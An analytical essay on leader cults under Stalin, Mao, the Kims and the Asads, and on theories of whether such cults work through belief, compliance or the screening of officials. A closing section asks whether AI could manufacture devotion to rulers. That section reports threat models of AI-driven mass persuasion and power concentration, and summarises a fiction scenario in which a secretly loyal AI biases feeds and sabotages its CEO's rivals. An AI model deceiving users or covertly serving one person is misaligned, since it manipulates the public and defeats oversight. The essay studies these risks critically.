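# Cults of personality and whether AI could manufacture devotion to rulers

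## What a cult of personality is and where the idea comes from

A cult of personality, or leader cult, is the organised, public and extravagant praise of a living political leader through images, texts and rituals. The best-known examples are those of Joseph Stalin in the Soviet Union, Mao Zedong in China and the Kim family in North Korea. The term covers both the praise and the system that produces it, whether or not the people praising the leader mean it. Devotion, meaning sincere attachment to the leader, is separate, and scholars still disagree about how much of it these cults contained. Some writers on AI expect the technology to produce devotion on demand, while others expect that rulers who have it will not need devotion.

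The historian Jan Plamper, summarising his book *The Stalin Cult* (2012) for the website Rorotoko, defines a modern personality cult at its simplest as the symbolic elevation of one person far above everyone else. He traces such cults to Napoleon III, who became emperor of the French in 1852, decades before Mussolini or Stalin took power. People venerate the leader as the embodiment of the popular will rather than as God's appointee, and the organisers use mass media to reach the masses. The leader is always a man, probably because men have held this kind of power and not because the definition requires it. Plamper also holds that these cults thrive only in closed societies, where nobody can publish criticism or start a rival cult.

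That last condition separates a leader cult from celebrity. A film star's fans can switch to another star, and newspapers can mock both. Popularity is also different, because it is an opinion people hold. A leader can be popular while his party limits the flattery, as the Chinese party did with Mao in the early 1950s. Leader cults are harder to distinguish from religion. "Cult" here has its old sense of worship rather than meaning a sect, and some of the rituals described below would fit in at a shrine. Xavier Márquez, a political scientist who blogs about leader cults, points out in *Ten thousand melodies cannot express our boundless hot love for you* (Abandoned Footnotes, 2012) that subjects worshipped pharaohs and Roman emperors more or less as a matter of course. The practice became puzzling and embarrassing only in societies that claimed to treat people as equals.

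### Khrushchev's speech

Karl Marx used the phrase "cult of personality" in a letter of 10 November 1877 to Wilhelm Blos, a German socialist. New World Encyclopedia's *Cult of personality* gives his original word as *Personenkultus*. The phrase was not widely used until Nikita Khrushchev, the new head of the Soviet Communist Party, popularized it in 1956.

Khrushchev spoke at a closed session of the party's Twentieth Congress on 25 February, not quite three years after Stalin's death. Delegates already had copies of Lenin's "Testament", in which Lenin proposed removing Stalin as General Secretary. Khrushchev's *Speech to 20th Congress of the C.P.S.U* (1956) begins with the complaint that the party had for years cultivated a belief in Stalin as a superman who knew everything and could not make mistakes. Khrushchev then read from the letter to Blos. Marx wrote there that he had never published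 the tributes he received from various countries, and that he and Engels had joined the Communists' secret society only on condition that everything favouring superstitious worship of authority be removed from its statute. The quotation let Khrushchev present his attack on Stalin, whom most of his audience had served, as a return to orthodoxy.

The charges were mostly about killing. According to an abridged translation, *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'* (1956), the security police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates of the Central Committee elected in 1934, and arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to that year's congress. Interrogators had tortured people into confessing. Khrushchev also blamed Stalin for ignoring warnings of the German invasion and for destroying much of the officer corps beforehand. He said Stalin had lost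 touch with the country, having last visited a village in January 1928, and knew farming from films in which the tables were loaded with turkeys and geese. Shortly before his death, Stalin proposed raising taxes on collective farms and their workers by 40 billion rubles, when everything they sold to the state in 1952 had brought them about 26 billion.

The passage on Stalin's official *Short Biography*, which Khrushchev dated to 1948, bears most directly on how a cult is made. Stalin marked the places in the draft where he found the praise too thin, inserted compliments to his own military genius, and expanded the sentence calling him the Lenin of today. He also added, in his own hand, that he had never let his work be marred by "the slightest hint of vanity, conceit or self-adulation". The proofs credited a party commission with writing the standard history of the party, but the final version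 named Stalin as the author.

Political scientists would call the system Khrushchev described personalist rule, meaning that one person, rather than a party, an army or a set of institutions, controls appointments, policy and force. In one of Khrushchev's examples, an official signed a directive on 1 December 1934, on Stalin's initiative, ordering the immediate execution of anyone sentenced to death for terrorism. The Politburo, on paper the party's leading committee, approved it two days later. Personalist rule often goes together with a leader cult, but the term refers only to who makes the decisions, not to what everyone else has to say about him.

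An obvious weakness of Khrushchev's account is how little blame it gave the party. He endorsed the party's campaigns against Trotsky's followers and the "rightists" in the 1920s, and said Stalin had played a positive role in them. He credited the country's victories to the party and the people. He said most of the Politburo had not known all the circumstances of the Leningrad affair, a post-war purge of officials. He blamed Stalin for the crimes, and his remedy was to give the party a larger role. Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian Communists, objected within months that Soviet leaders had once attributed everything good to one man's superhuman virtues and were now attributing everything bad to his equally exceptional faults. Neither version explained how the system had allowed Stalin's crimes.

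The objection is strong. One man can edit a biography, but he cannot paint the portraits, name the towns and write the editorials by himself, and many of the people who did were still in their posts in 1956. Khrushchev also asked the delegates to keep the matter out of the press. Party officials read the speech aloud at members' meetings across the country, but according to the British newspaper Morning Star it was not published in the Soviet Union until 1989. A copy reached the CIA from Poland through Israeli intelligence, as the Museum of Communist Terror's *De-Stalinising the Soviet Union* recounts, and the *New York Times* printed it on 5 June 1956.

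### Stalin

Stalin's cult was built mainly through pictures. Plamper dates its public start to late 1929, around Stalin's fiftieth birthday, and traces it through images in the party newspaper *Pravda* and oil paintings. Images of Stalin became scarcer between 1929 and 1933, and again in the worst part of the war. Plamper explains both declines as an effort to avoid associating Stalin with the disasters of forced collectivisation and the early defeats. The first decline may instead have occurred because opposition inside the party was still strong enough to make self-promotion risky.

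No ministry ran Stalin's cult. A state that preached collectivism could not comfortably worship an individual, so, as Plamper describes it, the work fell to a loose network of painters, editors, officials and patrons who acted largely on their own, though Stalin could overrule any of them. The painters policed one another. At a review session in 1949, a senior artist named Plastov criticized a colleague's unfinished picture of Lenin's funeral because the balustrade and branches filled the foreground and the viewer had to hunt for Stalin. Stalin seems to have regarded his public image as separate from his person. His adopted son liked to tell how Stalin shouted at his son Vasily, who had been trading on the family name: "You're not Stalin and I'm not Stalin. Stalin is Soviet power."

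Ordinary citizens mostly took part as viewers or readers. Officials had to do more, since by Khrushchev's account everyone was expected to repeat Stalin's opinions and admire their wisdom. The cult also used materials on a large scale. In September 1951 Stalin released 33 tons of copper for a single monument to himself on the Volga-Don Canal, in a region where people had lived in huts since the war. Plamper declines to estimate how many Soviet citizens believed what they saw. He studied how the cult's producers tried to gauge public reactions, which the archives can show.

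After Stalin died in 1953, his successors dismantled the cult. By the 1956 speech they had decided to replace the words of the national anthem, which praised Stalin and left out the party. In 1961 they removed his body from the mausoleum he shared with Lenin and renamed Stalingrad. Some attachment to Stalin survived or later returned. In 2010 the mayor of Moscow agreed to a veterans' request to carry Stalin's portrait in the Victory Day celebrations, for the first time in decades.

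### Mao

The historian Daniel Leese's book *Mao Cult* (2011), as Márquez summarises it, argues that the Chinese Communist Party deliberately built up Mao's cult during the civil war to counter that of its enemy, Chiang Kai-shek. The leadership restrained the praise after victory in 1949, and Khrushchev's speech at first led to further restraint. In early 1958 Mao announced that there were correct and incorrect cults. He defined the correct kind as reverence for truth, and presented himself as representing that truth. The famine that followed damaged his standing, especially in the army. Marshal Lin Biao, whom Mao put in charge of the army, responded by making the recitation of Mao's writings a central part of military life.

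Lin illustrates preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly saying what you don't privately believe because of social or political pressure. (Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria describes a whole population behaving "as if" it revered its president.) No one promoted Mao harder than Lin. Yet in a private note in 1949, he wrote that Mao's favourite trick was to make up an opinion for you and then refute it, and that he, Lin, should be wary of it. The note predates the campaign by a decade, so it doesn't prove what Lin thought in the 1960s, but nothing in his later conduct suggests that he had stopped being wary.

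Lin's army produced the *Quotations from Chairman Mao*, or Little Red Book. Leese's history of the book as an object traces it to a 1961 order that the army newspaper print a suitable Mao quotation every day. The editors borrowed a catalogue of quotations sorted by topic from a newspaper in Tianjin, and in May 1964 the army issued a volume of 355 of them for internal use. It went on sale to the public in April 1966. The Cultural Revolution began the next month, and officials were attacked for insufficient zeal. To protect themselves, propaganda cadres printed as much Mao as they could, ahead of even school textbooks. Civilian publishers printed 234.6 million copies of the book in 1966, and the official figure for 1967 was 370 million. The total had passed one billion by 1971. Mao's works used 650,000 tons of paper between 1966 and 1970, slightly more than all publications in China had used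 between 1949 and 1965.

Much of the rest came from below. Factories, work units and army units made several billion Mao badges between the summers of 1966 and 1969, according to Sinocism's *Badges of Chairman Mao Zedong (毛主席像章), The Cult of Mao*. They competed to make the largest, and some badges reached 30 centimetres across. Local factions put up statues without the party centre's approval. They settled on a figure 7.1 metres high on a 5.16-metre pedestal, 12.26 metres in all, to mark the dates of the party's founding (1 July), the start of the Cultural Revolution (16 May) and Mao's birthday (26 December). People performed "loyalty dances", even in regions with no custom of dancing in public. In August 1968 Mao gave a team of workers some mangoes he had received from a Pakistani minister. One Beijing factory sealed its mango in wax and set it on an altar. When the fruit began to rot, the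 staff boiled it and each drank a spoonful of the water.

It is open to dispute whether this was charismatic authority, which the sociologist Max Weber defined as obedience based on belief in a leader's extraordinary qualities rather than on custom or law. The mass receptions of 1966 look like an example. Students crossed China on free trains to see Mao, and many reported ecstasy at the sight of him although he made no great speech. Márquez is unconvinced, and suggests that crowds at a pop concert feel much the same whoever is on stage. Some of the students surely believed in Mao, but their ecstasy alone does not show whether they believed before joining the crowd or came to believe because of it.

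From late 1967 the army took control, and the rituals became compulsory. Work units had to ask Mao's portrait for instructions each morning. Shoppers and telephone callers exchanged quotations. Courts sent people to prison for years for accidentally destroying a copy of the Little Red Book. The party toned all this down after the Ninth Party Congress settled the leadership in April 1969, and people showed rather little spontaneous grief when Mao died in 1976. His successors withdrew the book in February 1979 and pulped more than a hundred million copies. But they did not denounce Mao as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, and the cult revived after 1989 in a looser, partly commercial form.

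### The Kims

Kim Jong Il, the son of North Korea's first leader, Kim Il Sung, drafted the "Ten Principles for the Establishment of the One-Ideology System" with the ideologist Hwang Jang-yop after becoming the designated successor in early 1974. According to *The Road to One-Man Dictatorial Rule*, by the Seoul-based news outlet Daily NK, the document came out on 14 April of that year, the day before his father's birthday. It has ten articles and 65 sub-clauses. Daily NK considers it the country's highest law in practice, above the constitution. The fifth article requires unconditional obedience to Kim Il Sung's instructions, and the tenth commits the country to handing down his achievements "from generation to generation".

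A commission of inquiry that reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2014 described what this meant in daily life. Every household had to hang, at a minimum, separate framed portraits of Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il and a picture of father and son talking, and had to keep them all spotless and bow to them. Adults wore a badge with Kim Il Sung's portrait. Each week, from childhood on, people had to stand up in a group, assess their own conduct against the Principles and criticise someone else before they could sit down. One witness's father was sent to a political prison camp for mopping up a spilt drink with a newspaper that carried Kim Jong Il's picture. The inquiry relied heavily on people who had left the country, so its evidence is stronger on the rules than on what people still living there believe.

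The media were more intrusive than in the other two cases. Besides schools, newspapers, television and film, there was a wired loudspeaker in every home, and officials checked that it worked. News readers on the trains learned to say the leaders' names in a special slow, high-pitched voice. The inquiry cites a press estimate that 3,200 "eternal life" towers, about 400 mosaic murals and a number of 23-metre statues cost a total of 200 million dollars.

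The cults of Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il survived their deaths, in 1994 and 2011. By 2013 the party had written Kim Jong Il's name into the Principles beside his father's. Khrushchev had something to gain by breaking with Stalin, but a Kim's claim to rule depends on his descent from the Kim before him. He therefore has reason to keep the old cult going, at least until devotion to his predecessors begins to compete with devotion to him.

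Kim Jong Un may have reached that point. When the UN inquiry reported, his picture was not yet required in homes. In July 2026, *Kim Čong-un posilňuje kult osobnosti. Svojimi maľbami nahrádza aj predchodcov* (HNonline, 2026) described a growing number of large mosaics of him, some where his father and grandfather used to be shown. State media then revealed the first official "Revolutionary History" of his life. *North Korea publishes first biography of Kim Jong Un's 'revolutionary' life* (Zwirko, 2026) called this a possible sign that tales of his childhood would follow. Two weeks later, *Kim Jong Un erasing prominent symbol of predecessors' top military rank* (Zwirko, 2026) reported that Kim appeared to be removing the emblem of his predecessors' rank of Generalissimo from major shrines, probably to strengthen his own cult relative to theirs.

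## Do leader cults work through belief or through compliance?

The simplest explanation of a leader cult is that it persuades people. *Two Models of Political Leader Cults* (Márquez, 2018) compares this propaganda model with a ritual model. In the propaganda model, the state uses its newspapers, schools and painters to show the leader in a good light and turn the power of his office into awe of him as a man. In the ritual model, people worship the leader, and taking part matters more than the message. The students at Mao's rallies, for example, may have become ecstatic because the students around them were.

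The best argument that leader cults work through belief is that people can come to support a leader sincerely because everyone else seems to, even if they don't think he is a genius at everything. Some will infer that the others know something they don't, and that the leader is probably competent. Others simply like to agree with the people around them.

Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Popularity*, tested whether describing Vladimir Putin's support as high or low changed it, using four surveys in Russia between November 2020 and September 2021. Putin's approval had stayed above 80 percent for almost four years after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, then dropped in 2018 after an unpopular pension reform. By the time of the surveys it was a little over 60 percent, which could truthfully be described as either high or low. Some respondents read that about 67 percent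 of Russians supported Putin and that this was a strong and stable majority. Others read that only about 67 percent supported him, fewer than in recent years. A control group read neither description. Describing his support as low reduced it by 6 to 11 percentage points. Describing it as high had no statistically significant effect in any of the surveys.

People in an authoritarian country might just be adjusting what they dare to tell an interviewer. To check, Buckley and colleagues added a list experiment to the largest survey. This method estimates support for a leader without any respondent revealing their own answer. One group sees a list of foreign politicians and reports how many they support, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list with "the President of Russia" added. If the first group averages, say, 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60 percent of people support the president.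 The "low" version also reduced support on this measure by a similar amount, so at least some respondents had really changed their minds.

I think this is good evidence for a modest version of the belief account. Some support for Putin was sincere, and some of that sincere support depended on the impression that others shared it. In several polls in the 2000s, 12 to 17 percent of respondents gave "has the respect of people around me" as a reason for supporting him. But a cult is supposed to raise support, and the experiments lowered it. The "high" version did not raise support overall, although older respondents did become more supportive after it. Buckley and colleagues suggest that most Russians already thought Putin popular, so this version gave them no news. The poll they cite for this doesn't fit well, since only about 42 percent of Russians in December 2021 believed that a majority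 supported the president. They also suggest that people pay more attention to bad news, which would be harder for a propagandist to get around.

A poll result is also something a sensible person might believe. Much of what leader cults put out is not.

### Acting "as if"

The Syrian state praised Hafiz al-Asad, president from 1970 to 2000, as the "father", the "gallant knight" and even the country's "premier pharmacist". The political scientist Lisa Wedeen did two and a half years of fieldwork there between the mid-1980s and 1996, and interviewed more than 100 people, including officials, peasants, sports coaches, film directors and dissidents. In her book *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), she concluded that neither most Syrians nor the people who wrote these claims believed them. Why would a regime short of money spend it on something so transparently phony?

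Wedeen argued, and restated in *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000), that the cult produced obedience without needing belief. Her argument starts from the absurdity of the cult's claims. When people repeat a ridiculous claim, onlookers can see that the regime is able to make them do it, whereas people might repeat a plausible claim because they think it's true. Syrians held up placards that together formed Asad's face, signed oaths in blood and put his picture in their shop windows. Each performance reminded other Syrians of the regime's power without the police having to act.

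People who performed devotion also put pressure on others to conform. A shopkeeper who puts up the leader's portrait to stay out of trouble makes the shop next door look disloyal if it doesn't have one. Because people can see others obey but can't see what they think, those who don't believe may each feel alone. People also learned from the cult what they could safely say in public, and it displaced political discussions they might otherwise have had.

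A story from Wedeen's fieldwork illustrates most of this. A high-ranking officer visiting a regiment ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and that the soldiers had climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. Another said he had watched the leader crush the sun in his hands and then light the earth with his face. Others described similar dreams until it was the turn of a soldier Wedeen calls M. He saluted and said he had seen his mother working as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. M was beaten and discharged, and later explained that by his mother he had meant his country.

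Wedeen heard this story from a close friend of M's a few days after it reportedly happened, so some details may be embellished, but it is still a useful illustration. The officer could not have been after information, because nobody can check a dream, and he can hardly have believed that a whole regiment dreamed about the president on the same night. He got each soldier to invent a compliment in front of all the others. Only M refused, and everyone present saw him suffer for it.

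Syrian humour complicates the argument about isolation. Syrians told jokes about the cult, and the regime let critical cartoons, films and television comedies circulate. When people laugh together at a joke about the president, they learn that the others don't believe either. Wedeen accepts that this partly undid the isolation, but replies that it can also strengthen the cult, because the people laughing have just acknowledged to each other that they all obey against their will. I think this is right up to a point. Knowing that your neighbour privately agrees with you doesn't endanger the regime unless you also know that he'll join you in the street. But the shared jokes do mean that isolation contributes less to the regime's control than the plain demonstration of power.

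It is also hard to separate the cult's effect from that of the police. The extravagant rhetoric spread from the Ba'th Party to ordinary life after the regime crushed the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama in 1982 and after Asad's brother tried to seize power in 1984. Imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s, and Wedeen thinks the cult had partly taken their place. But Syrians remembered Hama, and the same portraits might have frightened nobody in a country without that memory.

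Some critics complained that Wedeen's book treated Syrians as if they were all alike. Wedeen rejects this in *Ideology and Humor in Dark Times* (2013), saying that her research showed unbelief was widely shared, and that in any case the book was about flagrantly fictitious claims, which are unbelievable by definition. The second argument is weak because if the book covers only claims that nobody could believe, the finding that nobody believed them can't tell us about the rest of the propaganda, such as the claim that Asad kept the country stable. The interviews are better evidence, because fear would normally push people in a police state to overstate their admiration for the president, which makes their admissions of having none more credible.

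Wedeen has criticized her own book for asking a narrow question. It covered a small part of the official rhetoric, at a time when the party's language had become wooden and outdated. She had already noted in 2000 that the regime, as distinct from the cult, won some genuine loyalty by distributing goods and services.

Wedeen's later book, *Authoritarian Apprehensions* (2019), deals with Syria under Bashar al-Asad, who succeeded his father in 2000. He reportedly ordered his picture removed from all non-governmental buildings, and he and his wife appeared instead as a glamorous modern couple. The regime offered prosperity, order and peace among the country's sects. When mass protests began in March 2011, relatively few people in Damascus and Aleppo joined them for the first year and a half. Wedeen attributes much of this to an "ambivalent middle" that wanted reform but was also attached to order.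 She uses "disavowal" to describe how people know very well that the regime is corrupt but carry on as though it could be put right, and she now considers this more important than feigned belief. Disavowal is closer to the belief account, since these people sincerely wanted something the regime was offering, but they were not devoted to Bashar.

The uprising therefore isn't a clean test of the earlier argument, because the cult that Wedeen studied had already receded. It does show how quickly public obedience can disappear once people see others refusing. The regime survived by force for another thirteen years. In December 2024 rebels took Damascus after an offensive of less than two weeks. Much of the army did not fight, and crowds pulled down statues of Hafiz. This is roughly what one would expect if decades of displayed loyalty had produced little real loyalty, but exhausted and badly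 paid soldiers whose foreign allies were busy elsewhere might also have refused to fight, whatever they had once thought of the Asads.

More systematic evidence for the compliance account comes from China. In "Propaganda as Signaling" (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang used survey data to compare college students with more and less exposure to the state's ideological and political education. Students with more exposure were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the government strong enough to keep control and less willing to take part in dissent. If propaganda worked by persuasion, they should also have been more satisfied. Huang's data concern the party's ideology, not the worship of a leader. Huang also did not assign students to their level of exposure, so the more cautious students may simply have paid more attention in class.

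### Praise as a test of officials

The audience for the praise might be the ruler instead of the public. In *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator’s dilemma*, Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020) present a formal model in which a cult helps a dictator decide whom to appoint to which posts. Their model is an example of screening, which means learning about people's hidden traits by seeing who will accept something unpleasant. Here, the unpleasant thing is telling barefaced lies in public, which most people with some self-respect dislike, some more than others.

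Suppose two officials each value a post at 5, and only those who praise the leader can have it. Praising the leader means a loss of 2 for the first official and 8 for the second. The first gives praise, for a net gain of 3, while the second keeps quiet to avoid a net loss of 3. The leader couldn't see these losses directly, but can now tell which official has the smaller one by who gives praise.

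Loyal and unscrupulous officials both find it easy to praise the ruler. A loyal official is saying something close to what he believes, and an unscrupulous one doesn't mind lying. In an earlier paper, Márquez had treated this as a flaw in the scheme, because if opportunists praise as readily as loyalists, the ruler can't tell them apart. Crabtree and colleagues answer, as Márquez explains on Abandoned Footnotes, that a dictator needs both. He may want loyal people to run the propaganda and supervise others, and people without scruples to do the torturing and confiscating. Someone who will say anything is a promising candidate for the second kind of job. If each type also prefers the job the dictator would want to give it, how far people go in their praise can help him sort the two types. Otherwise the ruler has a problem, because unscrupulous officials are more likely to steal from him or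 betray him.

Screening works only if somebody declines to praise. Suppose the phrases become so familiar that the two officials' shame in repeating them falls from 2 and 8 to 1 and 4. Both are now below 5, so both officials praise and the ruler learns nothing. He has to ask for something more embarrassing, which might raise their shame to 3 and 9. Márquez uses the term "flattery inflation" for praise that escalates because ordinary praise no longer sets anyone apart. The ruler doesn't always have to ask, since an ambitious official has his own reasons to outdo his colleagues. The makers of Mao badges competed in a similar way, producing ever-larger ones.

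Fear has the same effect as familiarity. If the costs are again 2 and 8 and the ruler imposes a punishment worth 4 on anyone who stays silent, the second official loses 3 by praising and 4 by refusing, so he praises. The screening model therefore conflicts with Wedeen's account if both are applied to the same people, because universal participation makes a display of power most impressive but makes a screening test useless. They can both be true of one country if the public has no choice and the elite has some. Crabtree and colleagues limit their model to elites. The dictator does not watch ordinary citizens one by one, and few of them are in line for a post.

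Even for elites, the theory fits the history only in part. Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest associates, is about the best example. He coined the term "Stalinism", falsified votes in 1934 to help keep Stalin in office, and was so afraid of forgetting something that he filled his pockets with notes before meetings. He outlived nearly all his colleagues and died in 1991. But Márquez points out that Stalin did not need flattery to learn which leading Bolsheviks were ruthless, because he had seen them at work. Lavrenty Beria, who in Márquez's view would have betrayed anyone for an advantage, still ended up running the secret police. In China, the loudest promoters of Mao in the 1960s were not obviously more loyal than their rivals, and Mao distrusted them anyway. Márquez thinks that in both cases praise at the top mainly made it harder for rivals to combine against the leader. Once everyone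 has publicly agreed that one man stands above the rest, it is awkward and dangerous to be the first to suggest otherwise.

The model also does little to explain statues. When the government of Turkmenistan spent millions on monuments to its president, Saparmurat Niyazov, he was hardly the intended audience, and the officials who sat through the design meetings seem unlikely to have been proving their loyalty by doing so. Márquez speculates that the model fits flattery of Donald Trump by close associates better than it fits the classic cults. Such praise damages the associates' reputations outside the administration, so it's a believable sign that they have tied their fate to Trump's.

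### What the ruler cannot see

A ruler who compels praise has trouble learning what people think of him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so repression hides discontent from him and gives him more reason to be afraid. The usual example is Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania. In August 1968 he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia from a balcony in Bucharest, and tens of thousands of people cheered. In late 1989 he spoke on the same square to a crowd that party officials had assembled, and it jeered. He was visibly shocked in the video, and he was dead four days later. Crabtree and colleagues similarly argue that a dictator must not believe his own propaganda, and Márquez adds that one who merely enjoys the praise will be worse at interpreting it.

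In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) doubt that repression always leaves rulers less secure. They model two opposing effects of repression. It hides discontent from rulers, but it also makes discontent cheaper to crush because the security forces are already on the payroll.

Take a ruler who has a 30 percent chance of being popular. If he is popular, the public always shows support. If he isn't, frightened people show support anyway with probability *q*, which rises with repression. After a show of support, the chance that he really is popular is

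0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This comes to 81 percent under mild repression (*q* = 0.1), 46 percent at *q* = 0.5, and 32 percent at *q* = 0.9, which is hardly higher than before anyone cheered. Requiring everyone to take part in a cult pushes *q* towards 1.

The opposition sees the same crowds and makes the same calculation. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not already mobilised his forces. Suppose the opposition thinks a challenge worthwhile when the chance that he is unpopular exceeds 40 percent. Under mild repression that chance is 19 percent, so nobody challenges him and he faces no dilemma. At *q* = 0.5 it is 54 percent, and the ruler must either mobilise his forces, perhaps needlessly, or gamble that the cheering was real, as Ceaușescu wrongly did. In a very repressive state the ruler knows even less about his popularity, but mobilising is so little burden that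 he does it routinely and survives. Wintrobe's warning therefore applies best to intermediate levels of repression. This result comes from a model, which Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate with cases but do not test on data.

The ruler's survival therefore depends partly on what his opponents believe. Cheering that convinces nobody won't deter them. An election he could conceivably lose is more convincing, even if he rigs it somewhat. In the example with *q* = 0.5, a ruler who gambles without an election survives 46 percent of the time. With the best-designed election he survives 77 percent of the time, because he always wins when he is popular and otherwise steals as many elections as he can while keeping a victory believable. Ceaușescu did not have this option, because Romania allowed only candidates of a single "national front". Napoleon III, with whom Plamper begins the history of the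 modern leader cult, did have it. His supporters won the 1863 parliamentary elections by a large margin, but not unanimously.

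## Three views of what AI would do for a ruler who wants devotion

Few people who write about AI and political power mention leader cults, but their arguments still apply. A cult is supposed to get a ruler belief, obedience or knowledge of whom to trust, and AI might make these easier to get or unnecessary. AI could therefore produce sincere devotion, or it could let a ruler govern without it. The political science of cults suggests a third possibility, that AI would mostly produce more praise and the appearance of bigger crowds.

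### Making people sincerely loyal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes about the boldest claim. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists propaganda among the AI tools that could entrench an autocracy, along with autonomous weapons, surveillance and strategic advice.

Amodei's argument starts from how people already respond to chatbots. Some treat them as girlfriends, and some have developed delusions in long conversations with them, which people call "AI psychosis". He takes this as a sign that AI can have a powerful psychological influence even at its present level of intelligence. The cases show that some people become deeply attached to a chatbot, but a ruler needs them to be attached to him. The cases also don't show how people who never wanted an AI companion would respond to one.

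Amodei then supposes that the models become far more capable. By "powerful AI" he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, and in January he thought they could be as little as one or two years away. He also supposes that an AI agent interacts with someone for years and could use what it learns to shape all of that person's opinions. He expects this to be far more powerful than anything China's government could do through TikTok. The influence would also be tailored to each person, whereas *Pravda* had to print the same portrait of Stalin for everyone. He concludes that such models could probably brainwash "many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude".

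The last premise is that an unscrupulous leader uses these models to secure loyalty and suppress dissent, even under repression that most populations would rebel against. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He also names AI companies, which he admits is awkward because he runs one. These companies already have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could try to brainwash them.

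This last premise requires a lot of the leader, who has to control the assistants, keep rival assistants out, and get people to go on confiding in an assistant they may suspect of reporting to the police. Amodei also writes about loyalty and attitudes in general rather than worship of a particular man. He comes closest to discussing worship when he asks whether powerful AIs could invent a religion and convert millions of people to it, but that religion might have no place for a ruler.

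Amodei argues that immunising people against propaganda will work only if the defenders have AI about as powerful as the propagandist's, so the outcome depends on who has the best AI. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so whoever is ahead could extend their lead until nobody can catch up. Even if several governments had equally good AI, each could turn it on its own citizens, who would have none to defend themselves with.

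I find this reply more convincing for drones than for propaganda. A country can't ignore a superior drone, but a person can close an app, or disbelieve everything from a source they distrust, without having a better AI of their own. The reply is much stronger if people can't get by without the assistant.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, thinks AI may erode most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Her *Extreme power concentration* calls this "epistemic interference". Some of it could happen without propaganda, because AI development may be secret or too fast to follow. People may also come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, whether or not anybody intended it. And someone with better AI could run persuasion campaigns aimed at individuals. For example, a member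 of Congress might receive a lobbying effort designed for them alone, including money and superhuman help with re-election.

Hadshar is much less sure than Amodei that persuasion will become very strong. She writes that people's defences may already be quite good, and that AI may not add much to what human persuaders can do. She calls persuasion the least studied of the routes to concentrated power she discusses, and doubts that it would be enough by itself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she added that AI will also improve fact-checking, so people might end up better informed than they are now.

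Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that most people don't trust AI and would expect a company's chatbot to be biased about the company. Hadshar answered that one could have said the same about the internet, and people now believe a lot of what they read there. She expects events and information to come so fast that people will need AI to filter them. People might stop using AI if its advice became flagrantly bad, so she worries more about milder bias. She also thinks the information that reaches journalists and the Supreme Court may matter more than what reaches the general public.

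Mild bias is a poor way to produce devotion, though. An assistant can leave out an awkward fact about the president without anyone noticing, but people would notice if it told them that he lights the earth with his face. Hadshar's mechanism would mostly produce people who don't object. In the future United States she describes, the candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and voters go along because they are getting rich. Those voters are more like the Syrians who put up with Bashar al-Asad for the sake of order than the students who wept at the sight of Mao.

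Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a piece of fiction written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does go all the way from biased information to worship. In it, a chief executive has an AI that is secretly loyal to him. The AI writes his speeches, advises him on his appearance, tells him what to post and quietly sabotages his rivals. It also runs most social media feeds, or writes the code for them, and slightly promotes good stories about him. People come to see him as the most competent and visionary man around, and a "personality cult" spreads far beyond the country. He also gets credit for rescuing the government from crises. The scenario shows what the steps between biased information and worship might look like, but it doesn't give much reason to think that slight promotion would add up to worship, and it assumes an AI that is already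 superhumanly persuasive.

### More praise and bigger crowds

The argument below, that AI would mainly multiply displays of loyalty, is an inference from political science, and nobody in the literature on AI and power concentration seems to make it. The inference starts with the idea that praise helps a ruler choose his officials.

The two officials each value a post at 5, but the first loses 2 by praising the leader and the second loses 8. If 1 of each loss is the effort of writing the praise and the rest is the discomfort of publicly owning it, the discomfort is 1 for the first official and 7 for the second. An AI that writes the speech removes only the effort. The first official now gains 4 overall by praising the leader. The second would still lose 2, so he keeps quiet, and the leader can still tell them apart.

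The result changes if the officials differ in effort instead. Suppose both feel 1 unit of discomfort, but composing the praise takes the first official 1 unit of effort and the second, who writes badly, 7. Without AI, only the first gives praise. With AI, both do, and the leader can't tell them apart. So AI would ruin a competition in writing odes, but the leader could still learn something from who is willing to be seen reciting one.

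Job applications show how AI could make written tributes weaker evidence of devotion. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely written proposals fitted the jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. Before AI writing tools, workers who put in more effort wrote proposals that fitted better. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, more effort went with a worse fit, although the average fit was better at every level of effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent after the tool arrived. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead. A ruler whose officials all submit flawless tributes might similarly judge them by what they have done for him.

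The comparison is limited because an employer wants to know about ability, while a dictator wants to know about loyalty or shamelessness. Public praise by a named person is harder to automate, because a chatbot can write the words but the person still has to say them in front of others. At a meeting of Donald Trump's cabinet, his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, told him that he was the finest candidate in the history of the Nobel Peace Prize. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, connects the remark with Márquez's work on flattery inflation.

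AI might reduce the discomfort too. If everyone assumes that software writes an official's posts, he can privately disown them, and posting them is no longer much of a test of his loyalty. The ruler then has a reason to demand acts that software can't perform for the official, such as turning up in person or denouncing a friend, and flattery inflation would continue through those acts.

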